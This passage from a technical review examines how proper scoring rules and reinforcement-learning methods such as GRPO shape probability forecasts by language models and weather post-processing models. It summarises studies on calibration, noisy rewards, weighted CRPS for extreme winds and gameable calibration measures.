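where q(k) is the true probability and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when k happens. (GRPO adds a small constant to σ(k) to avoid dividing by zero.) Outcomes for which the rewards vary little therefore count for too much.

For a yes-or-no event, the two standard deviations are easy to work out. Suppose that the reports cluster around p, with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, the Brier reward is −(1 − p)², which changes with p at the rate 2(1 − p), so the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − p)s. If it does not happen, the reward is −p², and the standard deviation is about 2ps. The model is then learning as if the true probability were

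[q/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − p) + (1 − q)/p] = qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

The log score and every other smooth strictly proper score give the same formula. For p to be the best report when the true probability is p, the gain from a slightly higher report when the event happens, multiplied by p, must equal the loss when it does not, multiplied by 1 − p. This fixes the ratio of the two standard deviations at (1 − p) to p, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by switching to another of these scores.

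The formula multiplies the odds of q by the odds of p to give the odds of the target. If the true probability is 0.7 and the reports are already centred on 0.7, both odds are 7 to 3, so the target's odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. When the reports reach 0.845, the target is 0.927, and after that 0.967. Training moves the reports gradually, but the target is always higher than they are. If the true probability is below one half, the forecasts drift towards 0 in the same way. At exactly one half, the target equals p, so training does not correct a wrong forecast.

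In a tight group, the division preserves only whether the score rises or falls as the report increases. A report one standard deviation above the group's average has an advantage of about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, so its expected advantage is about 2q − 1. This creates the same incentive to exaggerate as the absolute error |p − y|. In the example with four rollouts, the expected advantages after the division are −0.66 for the report of 0.6, 0.10 for 0.7 and 0.46 for 0.8.

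There is no bias when the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale, because the two standard deviations are then equal. Bereket and Leskovec found that it appears as the reports begin to concentrate and grows as they become more extreme.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated data. Each of 20 categories of question had its own rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and in place of a language model they used a table that learned to pick one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second test, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of a laboratory experiment in which biologists had used CRISPR, a tool for targeting individual genes, to turn genes down one at a time. The model stated how likely it was that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Both tests used the log score as the reward. For comparison, Bereket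 and Leskovec also trained with PPO, which learns a baseline, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts.

| Method | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

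On the simulated data, the original GRPO learned to forecast 0.99, the highest available probability, for every category with a rate above one half, and 0.01, the lowest, for the others. When rates are spread evenly between one half and 1, their average is 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average, which is almost exactly the measured ECE. The AUROC also fell, because a forecaster that uses only two numbers can't rank categories on the same side of one half. Accuracy was 0.75 with all four methods, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed these problems.

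The CRISPR result is somewhat worse than a careful developer would get. The GRPO model's validation score began to fall early in training, and Bereket and Leskovec deliberately kept training it to see where its forecasts would end up.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much larger model on questions about world events. They trained it with and without the division, once using the Brier score as the reward and once using the log score. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse, while the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often as before. The division mainly harmed calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. They note that with three or more outcomes, the division could also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on the standard deviations.

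### One outcome per question

Without the division, the expected advantage is right, but each question still supplies only one outcome. In the four-rollout example, a report of 0.7 scores 0.01 higher than 0.8 on average, but it scores 0.05 lower if the event happens and 0.15 higher if it doesn't. The average difference takes about 340 independent questions of this kind to reach twice its standard error. If the developer knew the true probability and could use −(p − 0.7)² as the reward, 0.7 would score 0.01 higher every time.

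In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tried to measure how much random outcomes hinder learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a small model for coming close to the answer. Another treated an answer of 70 as a 70% chance of drawing 100 and a 30% chance of drawing 0, and rewarded the model for coming close to the drawn number. A third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 problems, the model gave the original answer about 75% of the time in the first version, 65% in the second and 67.5% in the third, so training on random outcomes was no better than rewarding format alone and may have done some harm.

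These runs also divided the rewards by their standard deviation. Levy regretted this in a later note and considered it a weakness of the outcome-based results. The division would have pulled an answer of 70 towards 100 even without noise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the division from the effect of noise. Levy also trained models on real questions that had already resolved, and they ended up answering 50% to everything. Noise is the more likely cause of this, as Levy suspected, because the division drives forecasts to the extremes. But Turtel and colleagues made progress with single outcomes, using 10,000 questions or more, so the noise does not always prevent models from learning.

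The market price can substitute for the missing probability, but a model that learns to reproduce prices will also learn the market's mistakes. Levy used the prices of the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, and three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters reached average log scores between 0.31 and 0.42, where lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. Levy calculated these scores against the prices too, so they measure agreement with the market.

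Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state, at any point in an NFL game, the chance that the team with the ball will win. Training on the result of each game failed. They instead estimated from past games how often teams in the same situation had won, and rewarded the model for coming close to that rate. If p is the model's forecast and f is the estimated rate, the expected value of −(p − f)² is highest when p equals the average of f. If the estimate is unbiased, the model therefore still does best on average by reporting the true rate, and the reward is much less noisy. For a true rate of 0.7, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.46, whereas a rate based on 400 past games has a standard error of 0.023.

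Training on single results also made the model's written reasoning incoherent. This can happen because every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, which depends only on the final number. If a muddled argument happens to end in 0.8 and the team wins, the model learns to write more muddled arguments. The gibberish in Turtel and colleagues' experiments probably arose in much the same way, although they dealt with it by penalising bad text. Singh and colleagues instead did not apply the updates to the reasoning. In one version, the model gives its probability without any reasoning. In the other, it still reasons in writing, but a "gradient mask" restricts the update to the tokens of the final forecast. The masked model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning.

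With direct prediction, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model not trained for the task. But its Brier score was no better than that of the frontier model or a simple table of estimates. The betting market scored slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the others lacked. A model that learns to reproduce win rates from past games can hardly predict better than those rates do.

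The remedy also needs a long record of similar cases. Football has one because thousands of games have passed through much the same situations. A question about a particular ceasefire or product launch has few precedents, and somebody would have to decide which past events count as similar. If the groups of similar events are too broad, the reward teaches the model to ignore the details that make a case different. If masking excludes the reasoning from the updates, the model can learn to state better probabilities at the end of an argument, but it gets no direct training in how to analyse the evidence.

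### Better probabilities or better evidence

A lower score after training can come from correcting the stated probabilities or from making better use of information. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report one of the larger improvements, and their figures show how hard it can be to tell which happened. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, with the log score as the reward, four rollouts per question and GRPO without the division. One language model wrote the questions from news articles, and another looked up the outcomes in later articles. They tested the trained model on 500 more questions of this kind and 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

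| Model | Metaculus, Brier | Metaculus, ECE | Generated questions, Brier | Generated questions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2472 | 0.2175 | 0.2432 | 0.1732 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.2390 | 0.2289 | 0.2481 | 0.1864 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.2111 | 0.1905 | 0.2260 | 0.1695 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.1793 | 0.1042 | 0.1979 | 0.0598 |

The trained model clearly beat a model with seven times as many parameters. Before this training, though, it had done hardly better on the Metaculus questions than a constant forecast of 0.5.

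Much of that was miscalibration. Shifting all the forecasts in each bin by the bin's average error lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, or 0.047 for the untrained model on Metaculus. Training lowered it by 0.068 in total. With only 293 questions, part of the measured calibration error is chance, and nobody could have known the exact shifts in advance. Still, Platt scaling on past questions might have achieved a good part of the gain with a tiny fraction of the compute. *Future-as-Label* does not include that comparison. Lightning Rod Labs, which developed the method, also ran the evaluation.

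Ye and colleagues tackle the question directly. Let q* be the probability that everything published by the forecast date would justify, let h be the probability that the articles the model has actually read would justify, and let p be its report. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the expected extra loss is

average of (q* − h)² + average of (h − p)².

They call the first part the information gap and the second the reporting gap. Suppose the model hasn't read an article that would justify a forecast of either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. Without the article, the best forecast is 0.6, but the model outputs 0.7. The information gap is 0.09 and the reporting gap is 0.01. Only a better search can reduce the information gap.

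In earlier training methods, the model received evidence that had already been collected. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues' system, the model searches an archive of dated news, opens articles and runs small programs before it forecasts, and the training updates apply to all these steps. The model forecasts each event on several dates, seeing only what had appeared by each date, so a single outcome provides a reward for several forecasts. The training data covered 1,028 Polymarket events with 3,965 forecast dates, and the model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters.

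On 230 events from March to May 2026, training reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Assigning equal probability to every answer would have scored 0.771. These figures are not comparable with the 0.190 reported by Turtel and colleagues, because many of the questions had more than two possible answers and Ye and colleagues use Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. On FutureX, a separate benchmark, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

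To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training. They then had several models forecast from these articles without doing their own searches.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
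| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model scored better with the articles the trained model found, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the trained model had learned to find evidence that also helps other models. Better reporting contributed about four times as much, since the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060 when both had the same articles. With no articles, it still led by 0.035. The untrained model scored 0.801 in that condition, which is worse than the score for equal probabilities, presumably because it was confident without reason. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities. More than half of the reporting gain may therefore be a general correction of overconfidence, of the kind recalibration also provides, and the rest appeared only when the model had articles to read.

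The two gains add up to 0.074, less than the total of 0.105. Most of the remainder comes from the untrained model, which scored 0.731 at the end of its own search and 0.702 when it only had to read what it had found. Training may have taught the model to cope better with a long search, but the two tests used different set-ups, which could also explain the difference.

Training the model to forecast each event on several dates also helped. A version trained on one date per event, with the same number of updates, scored 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Giving the model a notebook to carry from one date to the next did not improve its forecasts. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model was not rewarded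 for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

A model trained on evidence supplied to it did not adapt well to searching for its own. Ye and colleagues trained the same GLM model with an earlier method, OpenForecaster. The resulting model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. It scored 0.765 on the 230 events, worse than before training, but it improved on FutureX.

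According to Xu and colleagues, systems that retrieve and reason about evidence have approached the accuracy of human forecasters on selected sets of questions. In direct comparisons, however, human crowds still forecast better. Every model that Ye and colleagues tested on the 230 events of spring 2026 had a worse log score than the human crowd. On a geometric average, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the actual outcome about 70% of the probability that the crowd gave it. AlphaBet gave it 67% of the crowd's probability, and the untrained GLM model gave it 48%.

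The models could read only the news archive, whereas members of the crowd could use any source. A crowd's combined forecast is also better than its typical member's, so a model can trail the crowd and still beat many of its members. Xu and colleagues decline to rank systems across papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that some didn't describe how they had set up their agents and none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

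## Choosing which proper score to train on

The first experiments on Polymarket questions used the Brier score as the reward, and *Future-as-Label* used the log score. A model that reported the true probabilities would do best under either, but trained models rarely do, and different proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. One model reports 0.01% and another reports 5%.

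| Report | Extra loss, Brier score | Extra loss, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one model reports 0.01% while another reports 5%, the low report gets a clearly better Brier score on average, because it is off by about one percentage point and the high report is off by four. The high report gets the better log score on average, because the log score depends more on ratios, and the low report is 100 times too small while the high one is only five times too large. When the event happens, the low report has a log score of 9.2 and the high one 3.0, where lower is better. A developer choosing between these models, or between two versions of one model during training, would therefore pick a different one depending on the score.

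### Scores as averages over decisions

Which report is better depends on what people do with it. Suppose a reservoir operator can prevent £1 million of flood damage by spending £1,000 to lower the water level. This is worth doing whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.1%. At a true probability of 1%, the expected damage is £10,000. If the operator trusts the report of 0.01%, she does nothing and is on average £9,000 worse off than if she had lowered the water. If she trusts the report of 5%, she makes the right decision. For a builder who can spend £30 to prevent £1,000 of damage, the threshold is 3%. At the same true probability, he spends £30 to avoid an expected loss of £10 if he trusts the report of 5%, and rightly spends nothing if he trusts the report of 0.01%.

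If a precaution against an event costs a fraction c of the damage it prevents, a user should take it when the event's probability is above c. With the damage set to 1, the user's loss relative to someone who knows the outcome in advance is c if the forecast p is above c and the event does not happen, 1 − c if p is at or below c and the event happens, and 0 otherwise. This loss is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, because, for a given outcome, all forecasts on the same side of c get the same loss.

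Averaging these losses over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) for each, gives

loss if the event does not happen = ∫ c · w(c) dc, from 0 to p,

loss if the event happens = ∫ (1 − c) · w(c) dc, from p to 1.

Subject to technical conditions, all proper scores for yes-or-no events have this form and differ only in the weight. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, p² and (1 − p)². A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score, −log(1 − p) and −log p.

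If the true probability is q, a report of p leads to a wrong decision only at thresholds between p and q. Each threshold c in that range adds |q − c| · w(c) to the expected loss. In the example, the report of 0.01% is wrong for thresholds from 0.01% to 1%, and the report of 5% is wrong for thresholds from 1% to 5%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the 5% report has the larger expected loss because its range is wider. The log score's weight is about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.1% and only 34 at 3%, so under that score the 0.01% report has the larger expected loss.

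A developer can also choose the weight first and derive a score from it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two such scores. They belong to a family whose weights follow the beta distribution, which Buja and colleagues introduced in 2005. The table compares these two scores with three standard ones.

| Score | Weight on threshold c, up to a constant | Thresholds with the most weight |
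|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | All equal |
| Log | 1/(c(1 − c)) | Near 0 and 1 |
| Spherical | 1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^1.5 | Around 0.5, with 2.8 times the weight at 0 or 1 |
| Beta(2,8) | c(1 − c)⁷ | Around 0.125 |
| Beta(8,8) | c⁷(1 − c)⁷ | Around 0.5, with 90% of the weight between 0.3 and 0.7 |

Most users act when a forecast probability exceeds a threshold, and they have only one or a few such thresholds, whereas the Brier score averages over all of them. A model can therefore improve its Brier score and become less useful. Suppose a shop can spend £100 on sandbags to prevent £1,000 of flood damage, so its threshold is 10%. The true probability of a flood is 15% on half of the days and 60% on the other half. An old model forecasts 20% and 30% for these two groups of days, and a new one forecasts 8% and 58%. The new model has a better expected Brier score, but a shop that relies on it won't buy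 sandbags on the 15% days, when they cost £100 and would prevent an average of £150 in damage.

| Model | Average Brier score | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Old (20% and 30%) | 0.230 | £100 |
| New (8% and 58%) | 0.186 | £125 |

The new model's forecasts are much closer to the truth on the dangerous days, but the old model's were already high enough for the shop to put out sandbags. On the other days the new model's error is only slightly larger, at seven points instead of five, but it takes the forecast below the 10% at which the shop protects itself. The shop therefore stops putting out sandbags on those days and loses an average of £150 on each. The new model also has the better log score.

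Recalibration cannot have this effect on the data used to compute the observed frequencies, because on that data it never raises the average loss under any proper score, including the score for a single threshold. Most training can have this effect, because it improves some forecasts and worsens others.

### Five scores as rewards for one language model

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters when training a language model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, separately on each of the five scores in the table, with the same questions, settings and number of training steps. Their version of GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. That division could have hidden differences between the scores by pushing forecasts towards the same biased target.

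The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and were about outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965. The model was given summaries of articles published before the forecast date. In testing it answered each question five times, and the scores in the table cover all the answers. The event happened for 28.5% of the test questions, so always forecasting that base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

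| Reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training improved the Brier score with every reward, and the improvement was significant at the 1% level for all except Beta(8,8). The differences among the other four rewards are small and hard to interpret, because most of the rewards had only one training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with the log and Brier rewards, using three random seeds for each. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than that of the best four rewards in the table. The log-trained models had a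 slightly better average Brier score than the Brier-trained models (0.1651 versus 0.1662), and the two groups had the same average AUROC.

The log reward's advantage in calibration held up better. The average ECE over the three runs was 0.043 with the log reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward. Even here the runs overlapped, since the worst log-trained model had an ECE of 0.063 and the best Brier-trained model had one of 0.059.

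Beta(8,8) did worst on the Brier score, the log score and ECE, probably because it gives very little weight to low probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 3%, the extra loss from reporting 10% is over a thousand times smaller under Beta(8,8) than under the Brier score, when both have the same total weight. Most events in this dataset did not happen, so many forecasts should fall in the low range, where this reward barely distinguishes good reports from bad ones.

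In the main comparison, only the log-trained and Brier-trained models did best of the five models on the score they were trained to improve. The Brier-trained model had the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score. The Beta(8,8) model came last on its own score. With limited training, how much a model can learn from each question may matter more than whether the reward matches the final evaluation, but a single run per reward is weak evidence for this.

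Turtel and colleagues also estimated where the improvements came from, using a statistical model that splits a forecaster's errors into three parts. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, information is the part of the variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the rest of that variation. Over the three seeds, the Brier-trained models had more information than the log-trained ones, but also more noise and more bias. The effects of more information and more noise on a ranking can cancel out, which would explain the equal AUROCs.

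The difference could matter to a user who averages several answers, because averaging removes noise. In the main comparison, taking the median of five answers instead of a single answer improved the Brier score from 0.1655 to 0.1610 with the Brier reward, and from 0.1665 to 0.1627 with the log reward. The Brier-trained model gained more, as the estimates would suggest, but only by 0.0007.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Every reward used the same settings, and some might have done better with different ones. Answers were up to about seven times as long under some rewards as under others, so the runs used different amounts of compute. All probabilities were limited to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which capped the log score at 6.9, although its most distinctive feature is an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes. Three of the five authors, including the first two, work at Lightning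 Rod Labs, whose software built the questions.

### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

A forecast of a quantity such as temperature can have the right centre but a spread that is too narrow or too wide, and proper scores differ in which of these errors they penalize more. Suppose the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A normal forecast with half that spread has an extra CRPS of 0.046, and one with twice the spread has 0.092. The log score instead penalizes the narrow forecast more, with an extra loss of 0.81, compared with 0.32 for the wide one.

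Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the CRPS penalises a forecast that is too wide more than one that is too narrow by the same factor. This holds for any shape of distribution, as long as the forecast has the same shape as the truth. The proof uses two facts. The extra CRPS, ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, stays the same if the forecast F and the truth G are swapped, and it doubles if all the values double. A forecast with a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore has the same extra CRPS as a forecast of 1 when the truth is 2. Doubling all the values also means that a forecast of 1 when the truth is 2 has twice the extra CRPS of a forecast of 0.5 when the truth is 1. So when the truth is 1, a forecast of 2 has twice the extra CRPS of a forecast of 0.5. By the same argument, a forecast that is k times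 too wide has k times the extra CRPS of one that is k times too narrow.

The energy score behaves like the CRPS. The log score's preference depends on the distribution. It favours forecasts that are too wide over ones that are too narrow for the normal distribution and several others, but penalises both errors equally for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The CRPS penalises an error in the forecast's centre equally in either direction. Buchweitz and colleagues prove the same for the log score only when the distribution is symmetric.

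The asymmetry matters in training when the model can't represent the true distribution. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on settled days and 3 degrees on changeable ones, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the model has to forecast a normal distribution with the same standard deviation every day. Minimising the log score gives a standard deviation of 2.24 degrees, and minimising the CRPS gives 1.88. This is one way training on the CRPS produces narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood.

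The choice of score also affects which forecasters look best. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored weekly forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in US states from April 2020 to March 2023 and compared ten leading forecasters. The four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. Forecasts from a retail sales competition showed the same pattern.

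They also tested 30 climate models on summer temperature extremes, after correcting each forecast's average. Making the too-wide forecasts too narrow by the same factor improved the average extra CRPS of all 30 models. Making the too-narrow forecasts too wide by the same factor improved the average extra log score of all 30. Neither change made the forecasts' spread more accurate.

Buchweitz and colleagues also show that these asymmetries make hedging possible when conditions change after training. Suppose a forecaster has learned that the spread is 1 degree, but expects it to be either half or twice that in future, with equal probability. If she has to report a normal distribution, her best spread is 1.15 degrees under the CRPS and 1.46 under the log score. Although the CRPS favors narrow forecasts, its best spread is also wider than 1 degree, because errors add more degrees to the score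 when the true spread is large. Propriety still holds, because her best possible report is an equal mixture of the two distributions, but a model that can output only normal distributions cannot report that mixture.

### Putting more weight on extreme values

The CRPS of a wind forecast is a sum of Brier scores, one for each wind speed, and a developer who cares mainly about storms can restrict the sum to high speeds. The threshold-weighted CRPS with threshold t is

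twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, from t to infinity.

The threshold t here is a wind speed, whereas the thresholds in the decision examples were probabilities. The score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after replacing every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose t is 15 metres per second and a forecast puts half its weight on 12 and half on 18. If the outcome is 10, the forecast becomes half 15 and half 18, the outcome becomes 15, and the score is 0.75. An outcome of 5 would give the same score.

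This score is proper because it sums Brier scores over a fixed range of wind speeds, but it is not strictly proper, because it ignores how the forecast distributes its probability below t. Multiplying each day's CRPS by a weight that depends on the outcome would give an improper score.

In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) used the threshold-weighted CRPS to fit EMOS, which corrects the centre and spread of an ensemble. They took two-day forecasts from the UK Met Office's global ensemble for 124 British weather stations. They fitted the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. They set the threshold at each station's 80th or 90th percentile of wind speed.

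Compared with training on the CRPS, the new training improved the threshold-weighted score by an average of 0.8% with the lower threshold and 1.3% with the higher one. It also worsened the ordinary CRPS, which with the higher threshold was 3.6% worse for truncated normal forecasts and 2.9% worse for truncated logistic ones. The ordinary CRPS includes the part above the threshold, which improved, so the forecasts of everyday wind speeds must have worsened by more than these figures.

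The loss occurs because EMOS has only a few coefficients, and they determine the whole distribution. If the best coefficients for storms differ from the best ones for ordinary days, the choice of score determines which days the model fits well. Even when a model can represent the true distribution, the score affects which parts of it the model learns accurately from limited data. Wessel and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes from a distribution in which one parameter controlled the centre and another the upper tail. Using the CRPS, they could identify the central parameter much more precisely than the tail parameter, and the reverse was true with the threshold-weighted score.

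Ignoring ordinary days also leaves the model less data to learn from. When Wessel and colleagues fitted the model to single stations, threshold-weighted training helped little. It helped consistently only when they pooled many stations, and the higher threshold required pooling more of them.

Adding the two scores avoids much of the damage. Wessel and colleagues minimised

CRPS + γ · twCRPS,

which is strictly proper whenever the CRPS is, because every wind speed keeps some weight. With γ = 20 and a truncated normal distribution, the model kept nearly all of the improvement above the threshold, and the loss in the ordinary CRPS fell from 3.6% to 1.6%. Averaging the forecasts of a CRPS-trained model and a threshold-trained one gave a similar compromise. A forecaster can change the shares in that average later without fitting either model again.

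### Calibration in the tail

A better threshold-weighted score does not guarantee that the probabilities of extreme winds are calibrated, since the improvement may come from resolution. A forecaster is tail calibrated at a threshold t if the average forecast probability of exceeding t matches how often the wind exceeds it, and the forecast's distribution above t correctly describes how strong the wind is when it does. For example, the wind should exceed the median of that distribution in half of those cases.

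In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel and colleagues checked this for three-day wind forecasts at the same stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the observations exceeded. They compared EMOS, a neural network like Rasp and Lerch's, and a generative network that outputs samples. All three were poorly calibrated in the tail when trained on the CRPS, so using more flexible models did not solve the problem.

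Training the neural network 100 times from different random starting points produced networks with almost the same CRPS and overall calibration. But their calibration in the tail varied with the starting point, from fairly good to very bad, and a developer who looked only at the CRPS could not have detected the difference.

Wessel and colleagues then added a penalty to the CRPS, equal to 5 times either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct measure of the tail calibration error. The table shows the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers mean the forecasts became worse.

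| Model and penalty | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS, twCRPS | −0.1 | −14 | +45 |
| EMOS, tail calibration error | −4.8 | −187 | +65 |
| Neural network, twCRPS | −0.1 | +10 | +49 |
| Neural network, tail calibration error | −0.1 | −16 | +2 |
| Generative network, twCRPS | −0.2 | +1 | +49 |
| Generative network, tail calibration error | −1.0 | −42 | +57 |

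The threshold-weighted penalty nearly halved the tail calibration error of every model and barely worsened the CRPS. Penalising the tail error directly reduced it further for two of the models, but worsened other measures much more. The figure of −187% for EMOS is so large because its overall calibration error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail error fell by more than its overall error rose. For the neural network, the direct penalty barely changed the average tail error, but it made the 100 versions much more alike. It helped the worst of them most and could slightly harm those that were already good.

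The direct penalty is not a proper score, but it is zero for the true distribution, so a model that can represent that distribution still has its lowest expected loss there. For other models, the penalty can favour a less informative forecast because it measures only calibration. Both penalties also need enough strong winds in the data. Wessel and colleagues note that winds above 12.5 metres per second do not necessarily cause damage, and that they had too little data to study much higher thresholds.

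### Learning the weights from a decision

These studies assume that somebody can say which outcomes matter. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, instead learn the weights from records of how decisions turned out. They let the weight in the CRPS vary with the value of the outcome, and train a neural network to adjust the weights so that the score of each past forecast matches the resulting profit as closely as possible. The network can only stretch or compress the scale of the outcomes, in the same way for the forecast and the observation, and apply a straight-line rescaling to the result. These restrictions keep the score proper.

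They tested the method with real price data on a seafood distributor's monthly decision about how much tuna to buy. Buying too little loses sales, and buying too much incurs storage costs. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings by score and by profit agreed. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The ordinary CRPS had a tau of −0.22 on one part of the test data and 0.51 on the other. The learned score reached 0.70 and 0.79.

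The ordinary CRPS does poorly here because the distributor uses only one feature of the forecast. If tuna sells for 10 per tonne, costs 7 and costs another 2 to store when unsold, the most profitable order is the 25th percentile of demand, since (10 − 7)/(10 + 2) = 0.25. At that order, the expected gain from one more tonne equals the expected loss. A forecast can be badly wrong about high demand and still lead to the right order. In a case this simple, a developer can derive the appropriate score by hand from the prices. A learned score would be more useful when the decision involves many steps or takes too long to run for every candidate model.

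Shahroudi and colleagues used the learned score only to evaluate forecasts. They suggest training on it next, but that would make its weaknesses matter more. They warn that the weights may not carry over to new cases if the past decisions were unrepresentative. Training on the score would then do little to improve forecasts where the records happened to produce low weights.

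## Measures that reward something other than the true probability

People also grade forecasts with measures that are not proper, such as calibration error, a place in a ranking, or the score on disasters alone. Each favours reporting some probability other than the true one. Even a proper score can reward a wrong answer when a language model chooses the answer as well as its probability.

### Calibration error

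Always stating the base rate gives perfect calibration in the long run, and on a finite record it can even give a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than reporting the true probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.2 on 100 days and 0.8 on another 100. A forecaster who reports these probabilities will rarely see exactly 20 and 80 events, and these chance deviations give her an ECE of 0.032 on average. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day has an average ECE of only 0.023, although his expected Brier score is worse, at 0.25 compared with her 0.16.

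The ECE ignores the signs of the gaps it adds up. If a forecaster replaces all her forecasts with their average, only one group is left, and the positive and negative gaps offset each other within it, so her ECE can never increase. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, whatever the outcomes, this replacement never worsens the score on any calibration measure known before theirs.

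The difference is largest when no two forecasts are the same. Hartline and colleagues give the example of true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If the ECE is computed without bins, each truthful forecast forms its own group with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the ECE averages about 0.48. With 1,000 cases, a constant forecast of 0.5 averages about 0.013. Even a constant forecast of 0.51, which is miscalibrated, averages about 0.015.

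Foster and Vohra's procedure passes calibration tests without being given the base rate. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the procedure's expected calibration error over T days is at most proportional to 1/T^(1/3), so the bound halves when the number of days increases eightfold.

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can also correct her record as she goes. Haghtalab and colleagues consider blocks of three days in which the event has a probability of 0.5 on the first day, never happens on the second and always happens on the third, so the truthful forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 blocks, the event has usually happened on slightly more or fewer than 50 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.5, so truthful forecasting gives an average ECE of about 0.013.

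A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 0.5. If the event happens that day, she says 0.5 again on the second day, though she knows the event won't happen. If it doesn't, she says 0.5 again on the third day, though she knows it will. The event happens on exactly half of the days she says 0.5, so her ECE is zero, but her Brier score is 0.167, twice the truthful forecaster's 0.083.

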